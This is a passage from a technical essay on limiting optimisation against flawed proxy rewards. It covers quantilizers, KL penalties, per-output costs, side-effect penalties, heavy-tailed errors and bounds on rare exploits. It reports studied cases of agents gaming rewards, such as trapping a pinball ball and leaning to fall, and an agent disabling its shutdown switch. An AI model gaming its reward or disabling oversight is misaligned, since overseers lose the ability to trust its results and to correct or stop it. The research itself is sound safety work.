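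q (R(q) − m) = k

The left-hand side is the average amount by which the base distribution's outputs exceed the threshold, counting outputs below it as zero. The designers lower the threshold from the top until this average equals k.

For example, if the base distribution's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best q is √(2k). With k = 0.005, this gives q = 0.1. The top tenth then has an average score of 0.95 and the worst-case hidden cost is 0.05, so the guarantee is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is also the score at the threshold. If k is a hundred times smaller, the best q is 0.01.

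In the running example, k is 0.001 and the guarantee is 1.99. The good output and the exploit both score more than 1.99 and the ordinary output scores less, so q should be 0.1. This value of q is best for any k between about 0.00002 and 0.2. Imitating the base distribution gives the best guarantee if k is higher, and maximising does if k is lower.

The designers therefore have some room for error in estimating k, but they could easily exceed it. A sample of 100,000 outputs from the base usually contains no exploits, so designers who estimated k from such a sample would usually get zero and conclude that it was safe to maximise. They need an upper limit on k. If they see no exploits in 100,000 draws, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that exploits have a probability below about 3 in 100,000. If they also know that no output can do more than 1,000 units of harm, then k is at most 0.03,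 the best q is still 0.1, and the guaranteed true utility is 1.70. They cannot get the figure of 1,000 from the sample, so they need some other knowledge of how bad an output could be.

To be useful, a quantilizer also needs good outputs to find. Quantilizing works best when high-scoring outputs with low hidden cost take up much more of the base distribution than high-scoring outputs with high hidden cost. If q is too large, too many of the selected outputs are mediocre, as in the table at q = 0.5, where four fifths are still ordinary. If q is too small, too many are high-cost. In some cases no q helps, because every high-scoring output has a high hidden cost, and the designers would need a better proxy. For example, if we remove the good output from the running example and give its probability to the ordinary one, the base distribution's expected true utility is about −0.001, and quantilizing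 at q = 0.1 lowers it to about −0.01.

One variation is to sample from all outputs that score within, for example, 10% of the maximum. This excludes mediocre outputs but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. In the running example, the exploit has the highest score, 20, so the cutoff would be 18 and the exploit would be the only output left.

Designers can sometimes arrange the task so that a safe output scores close to the maximum. For example, if they want a robot to make one paperclip, they could cap the reward at one paperclip, so that no exploit can score higher, and leave steel, simple tools and a mechanical arm within the robot's reach. They can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, because they could make a paperclip from those materials themselves. There are probably many similar plans that work nearly as well.

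Even with a well-chosen q, the gain over the base distribution may be modest. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that quantilizing a generative model adds little optimisation power for a large increase in possible harm, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more capable. His first point holds if proxy rewards are normally distributed under the base. The top 10% then average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% 2.67 and the top 0.1% 3.37, so each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible hidden harm by ten but raises the average proxy reward by less than one standard deviation. A bigger model is a fair alternative only if people can trust its outputs as much as those of the smaller one.

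### When the proxy can also understate

So far, the hidden cost has never been negative, meaning that no output is worth more than its score. Carey drops this restriction but still assumes that the proxy reward overstates true utility by at most k on average over the base distribution. He reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but should then demonstrate them properly. However, large overstatements on some outputs can now cancel large understatements on others, so a small average no longer means that the costs are small.

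Suppose first that an output can be worth at most b more than its score. To find the new guarantee, compare each output's true utility with r(y) + b, the most it could be worth. The shortfall is never negative, and under the base distribution it averages at most k + b. Under a quantilizer it can therefore average at most (k + b)/q, which gives an expected true utility of at least

R(q) − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

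When b is zero, this is Taylor's bound. Carey proves that some quantilizer still has the best guarantee in this setting, if we count imitation as the case q = 1. But the last term quickly becomes large. In the running example with q = 0.1, setting b = 1 lowers the guarantee from 1.99 to −7.01. That lower figure comes from a scenario in which the exploit causes a loss of about a million and every other output is worth 1 more than its score. On average, the base distribution gains almost 1 per output and loses slightly more to the exploit, so the two nearly cancel. The quantilizer also gains almost 1, but it produces the exploit ten times as often. Imitation has a guarantee of 0.2 for any b, so it is safer here once b exceeds about 0.2.

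Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where the true utility can fall far below the proxy reward but cannot exceed it by much. Carey shows that either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee when the limits are reversed, so that the true utility can fall at most L below the proxy reward but can exceed it by any amount. The maximiser's true utility is then at least its proxy reward minus L, which is 20 − L in the running example. This is better than imitation's 0.2 as long as L is below about 19.8.

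Quantilizing does worse in this setting because it excludes some outputs, and those could be the ones with hidden benefits. If L = 1,000, the ordinary output could be worth 111 more than its score, while the good output and the exploit are each worth 1,000 less. These errors roughly cancel under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never produces the ordinary output, so it loses 1,000 every time and gains a proxy reward of only about 2. A maximiser could also lose 1,000, but its proxy reward would be 20.

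If true utility can differ from the proxy reward by any amount in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other policy makes at least one output more likely than the base does and at least one other less likely. A large enough harm from the first output, offset by a benefit from the second that keeps the base distribution's average unchanged, can make the policy's expected true utility arbitrarily low.

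This is a realistic worry for an agent with broad freedom to act in the world. Its actions may have large effects, good and bad, that the proxy reward doesn't measure. MIRI reports that Taylor had already shown that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer may multiply the harms of such actions while losing the benefits that used to offset them. In a narrow task, such as drafting a document to a known standard, it is easier to believe that no output is worth much more than its score.

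A stronger assumption about the base distribution removes the problem. Suppose the proxy reward's average absolute error under that distribution is at most k, so that understatements cannot cancel overstatements. Taylor's bound of R(q) − k/q then holds however much an output's worth exceeds its score. The proof is the same, with the size of the error in place of the hidden cost. This assumption is harder to meet because the score has to be nearly right for most individual outputs. If ordinary actions often have large effects that the proxy misses, k will be large and the guarantee will be weak.

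### Carey's experiments

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But Carey built some quantilizers and tested them on three tasks in which the agent's proxy reward differs from the true reward.

In Mountain Car, the agent drives a car that sits between two hills and must reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The true reward is −1 for every time step, and the proxy is how far right the car is. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns true reward for staying up and moving forward, while the proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, averaged over the attempt. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy is the game's score. A player can get a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The true reward is the score minus a penalty for the proportion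 of time the ball spends between the bumpers.

The base distribution in each task was human play. Carey recorded 901 attempts at Mountain Car himself, and he and a student volunteer produced about 3,800 for Hopper. The 380 games of pinball came from an existing dataset. To make a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate only those. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

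The maximisers earned high proxy rewards and low true rewards on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers on each task. The maximisers were fairly easy to beat, since Carey designed the tasks to study rewards that an agent can game.

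In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in his results the quantilizers consistently outperform only the maximisers.

The pattern also differs from what the theory predicts. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks where the true reward can never exceed the proxy. But the quantilizers did best in Hopper. This may be because, in Carey's data, leaning forward went together with good performance among the human attempts at Hopper, so the top hundredth by proxy reward were also better attempts at the real task.

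In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy reward. This suggests poor learning more than exploitation of the proxy, because an exact quantilizer's expected proxy reward never falls as q gets smaller. Carey notes that his quantilizers had access only to samples from the base distribution, and that a trained network only approximates the policy in the theorems. Small samples probably made both problems worse. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 attempts to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that copies four games imperfectly may do things that none of the human players did, and the cap of 1/q does not cover those actions.

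## How limiting a distribution differs from pricing each output

A KL penalty lowers the objective, and so does a fine on harmful outputs, which makes the two easy to confuse. A *per-output cost* is a fixed number c(y) that the designers subtract from the score of output y, however often the policy produces it. They might charge 50 points for an insult, for example. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) (r(y) − c(y))

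### Why a fixed cost favours a single output

This objective is an average of the net scores, r(y) − c(y), and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so a policy that always produces the output with the highest net score is optimal. If several outputs tie for the highest net score, any mixture of them is equally good. Changing c(y) can change which output scores highest, but always producing that output is still optimal.

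With three outputs, the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always produces the same output, and every other point is a mixture. The objective is linear in the probabilities, so its graph is a flat sheet above the triangle and reaches its maximum at a corner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same geometry for agents that act over many steps. If we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a many-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every reward function gives a linear objective on this solid.

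In the running example, suppose the designers subtract c from the exploit's score and leave the other outputs' scores unchanged. The exploit then scores 20 − c and the good output scores 2. If c is above 18, the policy always produces the good output and gets a true utility of 2, the best possible result. If c is 17, the policy always produces the exploit and gets a true utility of −980, just as it would if c were 0.

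### Why a limit spreads the probability

KL divergence is convex in the policy, so a mixture of two policies never has a higher divergence than the average of theirs. Always producing the ordinary output has a divergence of 0.11 nats, and always producing the good output has a divergence of 2.30 nats, which average 1.20. An even mixture of the two has a divergence of only 0.51. At β = 2, the mixture scores 1 − 1.02 = −0.02 on the KL-penalised objective, while always producing the ordinary output scores −0.21 and always producing the good one scores −2.61.

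Under a KL penalty, some randomness always improves the objective. Adding a little probability to output y changes the penalty by β(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) per unit of probability. This falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero, so it is always better to give y a little probability than none, however low its reward. *Will it Blend?* (2018) makes the same point about agents with a random reference policy. An optimal deterministic policy always exists without the penalty but may not exist with it.

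A quantilizer still maximises a linear objective, but its cap on each output's probability cuts corners off the triangle. With q = 0.5, the good output can have a probability of at most 20% and the exploit at most 0.0002%, so the ordinary output gets the remaining 80%. An output can receive all the probability only if its base probability is at least q, and almost no individual paragraph or plan is that likely under the base distribution.

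Spreading probability across outputs protects against exploits only if the spread follows the base distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each output's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. This prevents collapse and makes the policy produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. In the running example, the policy would produce the exploit 20 times out of 22.

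### Charging for rarity

Suppose the designers charge each output for being rare under the base distribution, with c(y) = −β log π0(y). An output with a base probability of one half then costs 0.69β, and one with a probability of one in a million costs 13.8β. This looks like a KL penalty, since both discourage outputs that the base rarely produces. But the KL penalty also includes the policy's entropy, H(π):

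β KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) (−β log π0(y)) − β H(π)

The first term, the expected charge, is linear in the policy, but the entropy is not. Dropping the entropy term therefore turns a limit on the distribution into a charge on each output, and the optimal policy again puts all its probability on a single output. Here are the net scores in the running example.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Output always chosen |
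|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.85 | 13.09 | Exploit |
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.30 | 6.18 | Exploit |
| 1.5 | −0.16 | −1.45 | −0.72 | Ordinary |
| 2 | −0.21 | −2.61 | −7.63 | Ordinary |

The policy always produces the exploit when β is below about 1.46 and the ordinary output when β is above it. It never produces the good output, which beats the ordinary one only when β is below 0.91 and beats the exploit only when β is above 1.56. True utility is therefore either −980 or 0, both worse than the 0.20 the designers would get by sampling from the base distribution. The good output would win at some β only if its proxy reward were above 3.2.

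The switch happens at the same β at which the KL penalty's optimal policy, π*, makes the exploit and the ordinary output equally likely. This is because the net score r(y) + β log π0(y) equals β log π*(y) plus a constant, so the output with the highest net score is also the most likely one under π*. At β = 2, π* produces the ordinary output 75.4% of the time, while maximising the net score produces it every time.

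A per-output penalty also depends on how finely we divide the outputs. Suppose the good output is an answer with a million equally likely wordings. Each wording then has a base probability of about one in ten million, lower than the exploit's. The exploit now has a higher reward and a smaller penalty than any wording, so it scores higher than all of them at every β. Under a KL penalty, the policy can spread its probability over the million wordings, and the entropy term exactly cancels the increase in the per-output penalty. At β = 2, the total probability of the good answer stays at 22.8%.

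Carey criticises mixed objectives of this kind. As far as he knew in 2019, every published method for combining imitation with optimisation used a weighted sum of an imitation reward and an optimisation reward. He points out that when the actions form a continuum, an algorithm that picks one action to maximise such a sum can have an unbounded hidden cost. This is because the base distribution gives every individual action zero probability, so any fixed choice has an infinite density ratio.

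With finitely many outputs the ratio is finite, but it can be far too large to be useful. If the base model gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a base probability of about 10^−60. A policy that always gives this answer could have 10^60 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. Carey's argument doesn't apply to a KL penalty that keeps its entropy term, because the optimal policy is then random. If the rewards are bounded, its density ratios, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, stay finite however finely we divide the outputs.

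### The charge in training code

RLHF code often does subtract a number from each output's reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL-penalised objective is the expected value of a modified reward:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))

Printing the second term for a batch of outputs gives one number per output, like a list of fines, but each number depends on π and so changes whenever training changes the policy. In the running example with β = 2, the values start at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the base distribution, and end up as follows.

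| Output | Proxy reward | Charge at the start | Charge at the optimum | Net score at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Good | 2 | 0 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| Exploit | 20 | 0 | 19.65 | 0.35 |

At the optimum, every output has the same net score. If one output had a higher net score than the rest, producing it more often would improve the policy, but would also raise that output's penalty until the advantage disappeared.

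Now suppose the programmer freezes the charges at their final values, so that each output carries a fixed charge. Every policy then scores 0.35, and the objective no longer favours the policy that was optimal before. If the evaluator then raised the exploit's score by 0.01, the best policy would be to produce the exploit every time. If the charges kept adjusting, the same change would raise the exploit's odds by only half a per cent.

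In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove that this problem is general. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some convex objectives do not, so no fixed reward can replace them. The authors instead let the reward change. In each round, one algorithm sets the reward in response to the policies so far, and another finds the best policy for that reward. Each round's policy may be deterministic, but the average of the policies approaches the optimum of the convex objective.

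*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) treats the KL penalty as a game against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. The charge β log(π(y)/π0(y)) is the amount the adversary would subtract from output y's reward to do the most damage to the current policy. The agent hedges against these changes by randomising. But the adversary can only choose reductions for which the average of exp(reduction/β) under the base distribution is at most 1. At β = 2, it could take at most 27.6 points off the exploit's score, so the hedge does not cover a hidden harm of 1,000 points.

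### What the designers have to know

Penalising individual outputs works only on exploits that the designers have recognised, and penalising only some exploits may help very little. If there are a thousand exploits and the designers penalise 999, an optimal policy will always produce the remaining one.

A limit would cover all thousand outputs without anyone having to list them, as long as the base distribution rarely produces them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple picked is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected any of them.

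Penalising harmful outputs directly is better than limiting the distribution when the designers know what the harm is and can detect it reliably. It may be the only good option when the harm is common in the base distribution. Suppose a tenth of the base model's answers contain an insult, and the evaluator rates insulting answers highly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might then insult the user every time without exceeding its cap. A large enough penalty for insults would prevent this.

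### Side-effect penalties

Some researchers have tried to design costs that do not need a list of harms. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which charges an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could expect to collect towards that goal if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. The agent's score for the action is

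R(s, a) − λ Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the proxy reward, ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cost depends on the state and the action, but not on how often the policy takes that action. AUP is therefore a per-output cost, and an optimal agent has no need to randomise.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds where the easiest route to a goal had a side effect, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. As few as five random auxiliary goals produced conservative behaviour. So a penalty can work without anyone listing the harms, provided it measures something they have in common.

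But the penalty depends heavily on how it is measured. In one test, a switch would turn the agent off unless the agent disabled it within two time steps. Under the simplest version of AUP, the agent disabled the switch. The penalty compared acting with doing nothing for a single step. The agent could still disable the switch after that step, so the two options looked almost equally good for any goal that required staying on. In a worked example with one such goal and the discount rate from the experiments, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives 250. Looking several steps ahead restores the missing penalty.

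The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted may rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

AUP also produces the abrupt switch in behaviour typical of a per-output penalty. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was then exactly λ and the net reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

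Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a safe baseline action, such as deferring to a person. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

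new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where η is a step size and α is the average loss that the designers will tolerate. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps relax it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof relies on the agent falling back on the baseline action once λ is high enough. But if every overseer gives an exploit the same score as the baseline, the exploit's penalty is zero at any λ. The system also learns only from harm that it observes, so the method suits frequent, visible and tolerable mistakes much better than a single disaster.

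Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to larger simulated worlds and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. They give a good reason for not writing a separate penalty for each harm: one action can have too many effects to list. But AUP detects only harms that change what the agent can do. A false but persuasive answer might leave all of the agent's abilities unchanged, in which case AUP would not penalise it.

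### Using a cost and a limit together

Designers can subtract a cost c(y) from the proxy reward r(y) and keep the KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to π0(y) exp((r(y) − c(y))/β), so a cost of c divides an output's odds by exp(c/β) relative to an output with no cost. In the running example, a cost of 10 on the exploit doesn't change which output the optimiser picks without a KL penalty, because the exploit's net score of 10 is still higher than the good output's 2. With a KL penalty at β = 2, the same cost cuts the exploit's probability from 1.8% to 0.013% and raises the expected true utility from −17.6 to 0.34. A cost that is much too low to work alone can therefore still help when combined with a KL penalty.

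The same penalty on the exploit would make no difference to a quantilizer, because the exploit would still rank first. If the designers can recognise certain harmful outputs with certainty, it is simpler to remove them from the base distribution and then quantilize what remains. If the removed outputs had a total base probability of p, the density ratio to the original base is at most 1/(q(1 − p)). Removing half of the base distribution with q = 0.1 therefore raises the cap from 10 to 20, which doubles the worst-case expected harm from outputs the designers did not recognise as harmful.

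### The price of randomising

Randomising is wasteful when the evaluator is right. If the exploit did not exist, always choosing the good output would earn 2, but the optimal policy under a KL penalty at β = 2 would earn only about 0.46. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar objection to weaker optimisation in general. It argues that such methods restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, which significantly reduces performance, and that they are unlikely to be a cost-effective safeguard. A well-aimed penalty on individual outputs, by contrast, leaves the agent free to do anything harmless.

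A quantilizer gives up more performance when good outputs are rarer in the base distribution. If only one output in a thousand were good, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce a good one at most 1% of the time.

Randomising also makes a system harder to test, because a user may not receive the output a tester approved. The risk of an exploit grows with the number of draws. If each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an exploit, 100,000 independent draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

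The designers could instead draw one output from the quantilizer and use it every time. The expected hidden cost per use would be the same, because the guarantee averages over which output they draw. But they would have a 99.999% chance of never producing the exploit and a 0.001% chance of producing it every time. For a single document or plan, people could at least inspect the chosen output before using it.

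## How tightly each limit holds down rare bad outputs

In the running example, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 2 has a KL divergence of only 0.235 nats from the base distribution, compared with 2.303 nats for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Yet it produces the exploit about 1,800 times as often. A low KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how often a policy does something rare and terrible. But for each kind of limit, designers can calculate the highest probability of a rare bad output that the limit allows.

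### The most that each limit allows

Let E be a set of outputs, such as all the exploits, with total probability p under the base distribution and P under the policy. The designers need to know p, or an upper limit on it, but not which outputs belong to E.

With a density-ratio cap of 1/q, no output in E becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so neither does the whole set:

P ≤ p/q

For a KL budget of K nats, sort the outputs into two groups, those in E and those outside it. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so

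P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The left-hand side is at least P log(1/p) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P, and that entropy is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

P ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/p)

The chi-squared divergence, X, is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² under the base distribution. The extra probability P − p is the average of π/π0 − 1, counting only the outputs in E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, which here are at most X and p. So

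P ≤ p + √(X·p)

We can compare the three limits by setting each to its value for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The quantilizer's density ratio is 10 on a tenth of the base distribution and 0 on the rest. That gives a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.303 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9.

| Base probability of E | KL at most 2.303 | Chi-squared at most 9 | Density ratio at most 10 |
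|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 43% | 9.6% | 1% |
| One in a million | 22% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | 14% | 0.0095% | 0.000001% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the density-ratio bound by a factor of a thousand and the chi-squared bound by a factor of about 32. From one in a million to one in a billion, the KL bound falls by only a third. (A limit on total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is weaker still, because it lets P rise by the full amount of the limit however rare E is.)

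The KL bound is slightly loose at this budget. Solving the inequality exactly gives a maximum of 20.3% for an event with a base probability of one in a million. The bound is very loose for small budgets, since it never falls below log 2/log(1/p), which is 5% here. Under the exact inequality, a KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats to match the quantilizer's guarantee of one in 100,000. That budget would let the good output's probability rise only from 10% to about 10.16%.

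These are worst cases over all policies. In the running example, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward comes close to the worst case under the KL budget but not under the chi-squared budget.

| Limit | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 2.303 | 57.8% | 22.7% | 19.5% | 4.35 | −190 |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 0.04% | 99.95% | 0.01% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
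| Density ratio at most 10 | 0 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 2.00 | 1.99 |

The three limits belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses in place of KL. A Rényi divergence has an order α, and a higher order gives more weight to large density ratios. The divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + X) at order 2, and is the logarithm of the largest density ratio at infinite order. A quantilizer has a divergence of log(1/q) at every order. With a budget of log(1/q), P is at most (p/q)^((α − 1)/α). For q = 0.1 and an event with a base probability of one in a million, this bound is 0.32% at order 2, 0.018% at order 4 and 0.001% at infinite order.

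### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

How much a policy can gain from rare outputs depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for proxy rewards that are heavy-tailed under the base distribution and have a finite average. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an expected proxy reward above the target.

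The proof constructs the policy by picking a threshold t and multiplying the probability of every output that scores above t by the same factor, so that their total probability rises to c/t. It scales the other probabilities down slightly. The boosted outputs each score more than t, so the expected proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/p), where p is the base probability of scoring above t. If p shrinks exponentially as t rises, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the KL divergence levels off at a positive value. If p shrinks more slowly, the KL divergence falls to zero.

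Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. The average score is 2, and a score above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raise that probability to 0.00001. Scores above a million average two million, so the expected score rises by 0.00001 × 2,000,000 = 20. The KL divergence is

0.00001 × log(0.00001/0.000000000001) − 0.00001 ≈ 0.00015 nats

The last term comes from scaling down the probabilities of the other outputs. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017.

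A higher threshold allows a larger gain in average score for a smaller KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above one billion to one in a million adds 2,000 to the average and about 0.00003 nats to the KL divergence. A KL penalty doesn't help either, whatever the value of β. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base distribution. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite, so the objective has no maximum.

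If the extreme scores come from errors and true utility is not heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base distribution has almost the same expected true utility as that distribution, however high its expected score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The outcome is milder than in the running example, because the designers end up about as well off as if they had not optimised. It is worse if the outputs with extreme scores are also harmful.

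The theorem also applies to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the finished text. Reweighting whole texts by their rewards then corresponds to some rule for choosing each token. The divergences at each token add up to the divergence between the two distributions over texts.

Other limits keep the gain finite under weaker conditions. A density-ratio cap only needs scores to have a finite average. With the 1/x² tail, a cap of 10 lets the average rise from 2 to at most 6.3. A chi-squared limit of X needs a finite variance, because the gain in expected reward is at most √X times the standard deviation of the reward. The 1/x² tail just fails this condition, so a chi-squared limit of 9 allows an unlimited gain in principle, but the gain grows very slowly. A policy that favours outputs in proportion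 to their score, counting any score above a million as a million, gains about 15. Raising that ceiling to a trillion increases the gain only to 22. The policy that added 20 to the average with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 and a density ratio of ten million, so either of these other limits would have ruled it out.

Designers usually estimate a divergence from a sample of the policy's outputs. A sample of 10,000 would include one of these extreme outputs less than a tenth of the time, and without one, an estimate of any of these divergences would look reassuring.

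### When a KL penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues also consider a proxy reward that is the sum of the true utility V and an independent error. They prove that if V and the error are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero.

When Z is finite at every β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp((V + error)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(error/β). Since the true utility V and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the designers get the same true utility as they would from a perfect score at the same β. Errors of this kind use up some of the KL divergence but do no other harm, even if they are much larger than the real differences between outputs.

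This result depends mainly on the error being independent of true utility, V, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of V. In their counterexample, V has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors on mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher scores should therefore push V towards 1 (they give the limit as 0). If the error were the same size but independent, V would rise without limit.

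Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, produce heavy-tailed scores. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

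Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about e^−1340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base distribution, but its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. In this case, the exploit's rarity protected against it because its score was modest.

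They conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed, with several reservations. A light-tailed total score suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't guarantee them. Their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and future reward models may behave differently. A model with a limited text length also has finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Those scores could still do damage if they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values.

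If the tails are light, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true utility are related, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. The exploit in the running example is of this type. Its score is finite, and a KL limit fails to contain it even without a heavy tail.

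Kwa and colleagues prove in their negative theorem that policies with a high proxy reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. They think that under a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which could bring real improvement too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. A system might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits score highly enough, such a system gains more by giving up quality and using the budget for exploits than by exploiting less often.

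### What a strict quantilizer gains

A quantilizer limits the harm from heavy-tailed errors, but it may also stop producing any benefit. Kwa and colleagues model a satisficing agent as one that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which is also what a quantilizer does. They assume that the error is independent of true utility and has a heavy tail, substantially heavier than that of true utility. Under these assumptions, the expected true utility of the selected outputs returns to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises.

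This is because a very high total almost always comes from one very large error. Outputs with high true utility need a slightly smaller error to reach that total, but when errors are heavy-tailed, a slightly smaller error is hardly more common.

Suppose that true utility has a standard normal distribution and that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², as before. The base distribution's average true utility is 0. Quantilizing at q = 0.1 raises it to about 0.7, but it falls to 0.2 at q = 0.01 and to 0.02 at q = 0.0001. The average proxy reward rises from 2 under the base distribution to around 200 at q = 0.0001.

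This is consistent with Taylor's guarantee that expected true utility is at least R(q) − k/q, where R(q) is the average proxy reward in the top fraction q and k/q is the bound on hidden harm. In this example k is 2, so at q = 0.0001 the guaranteed minimum is about 200 − 20,000 = −19,800. A benefit is guaranteed only when R(q) is higher than k/q. As with a KL penalty, designers who watched only the proxy reward would not notice that they had passed the best setting.

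Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result. If the error is independent of true utility, its tail falls faster than every exponential, and true utility has no upper limit, then raising the threshold raises expected true utility without limit. So the tail of the error distribution matters for quantilizers as well as for KL penalties. With heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true utility, a strict quantilizer gains little or nothing over the base, but it doesn't do worse.

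### Chi-squared regularisation

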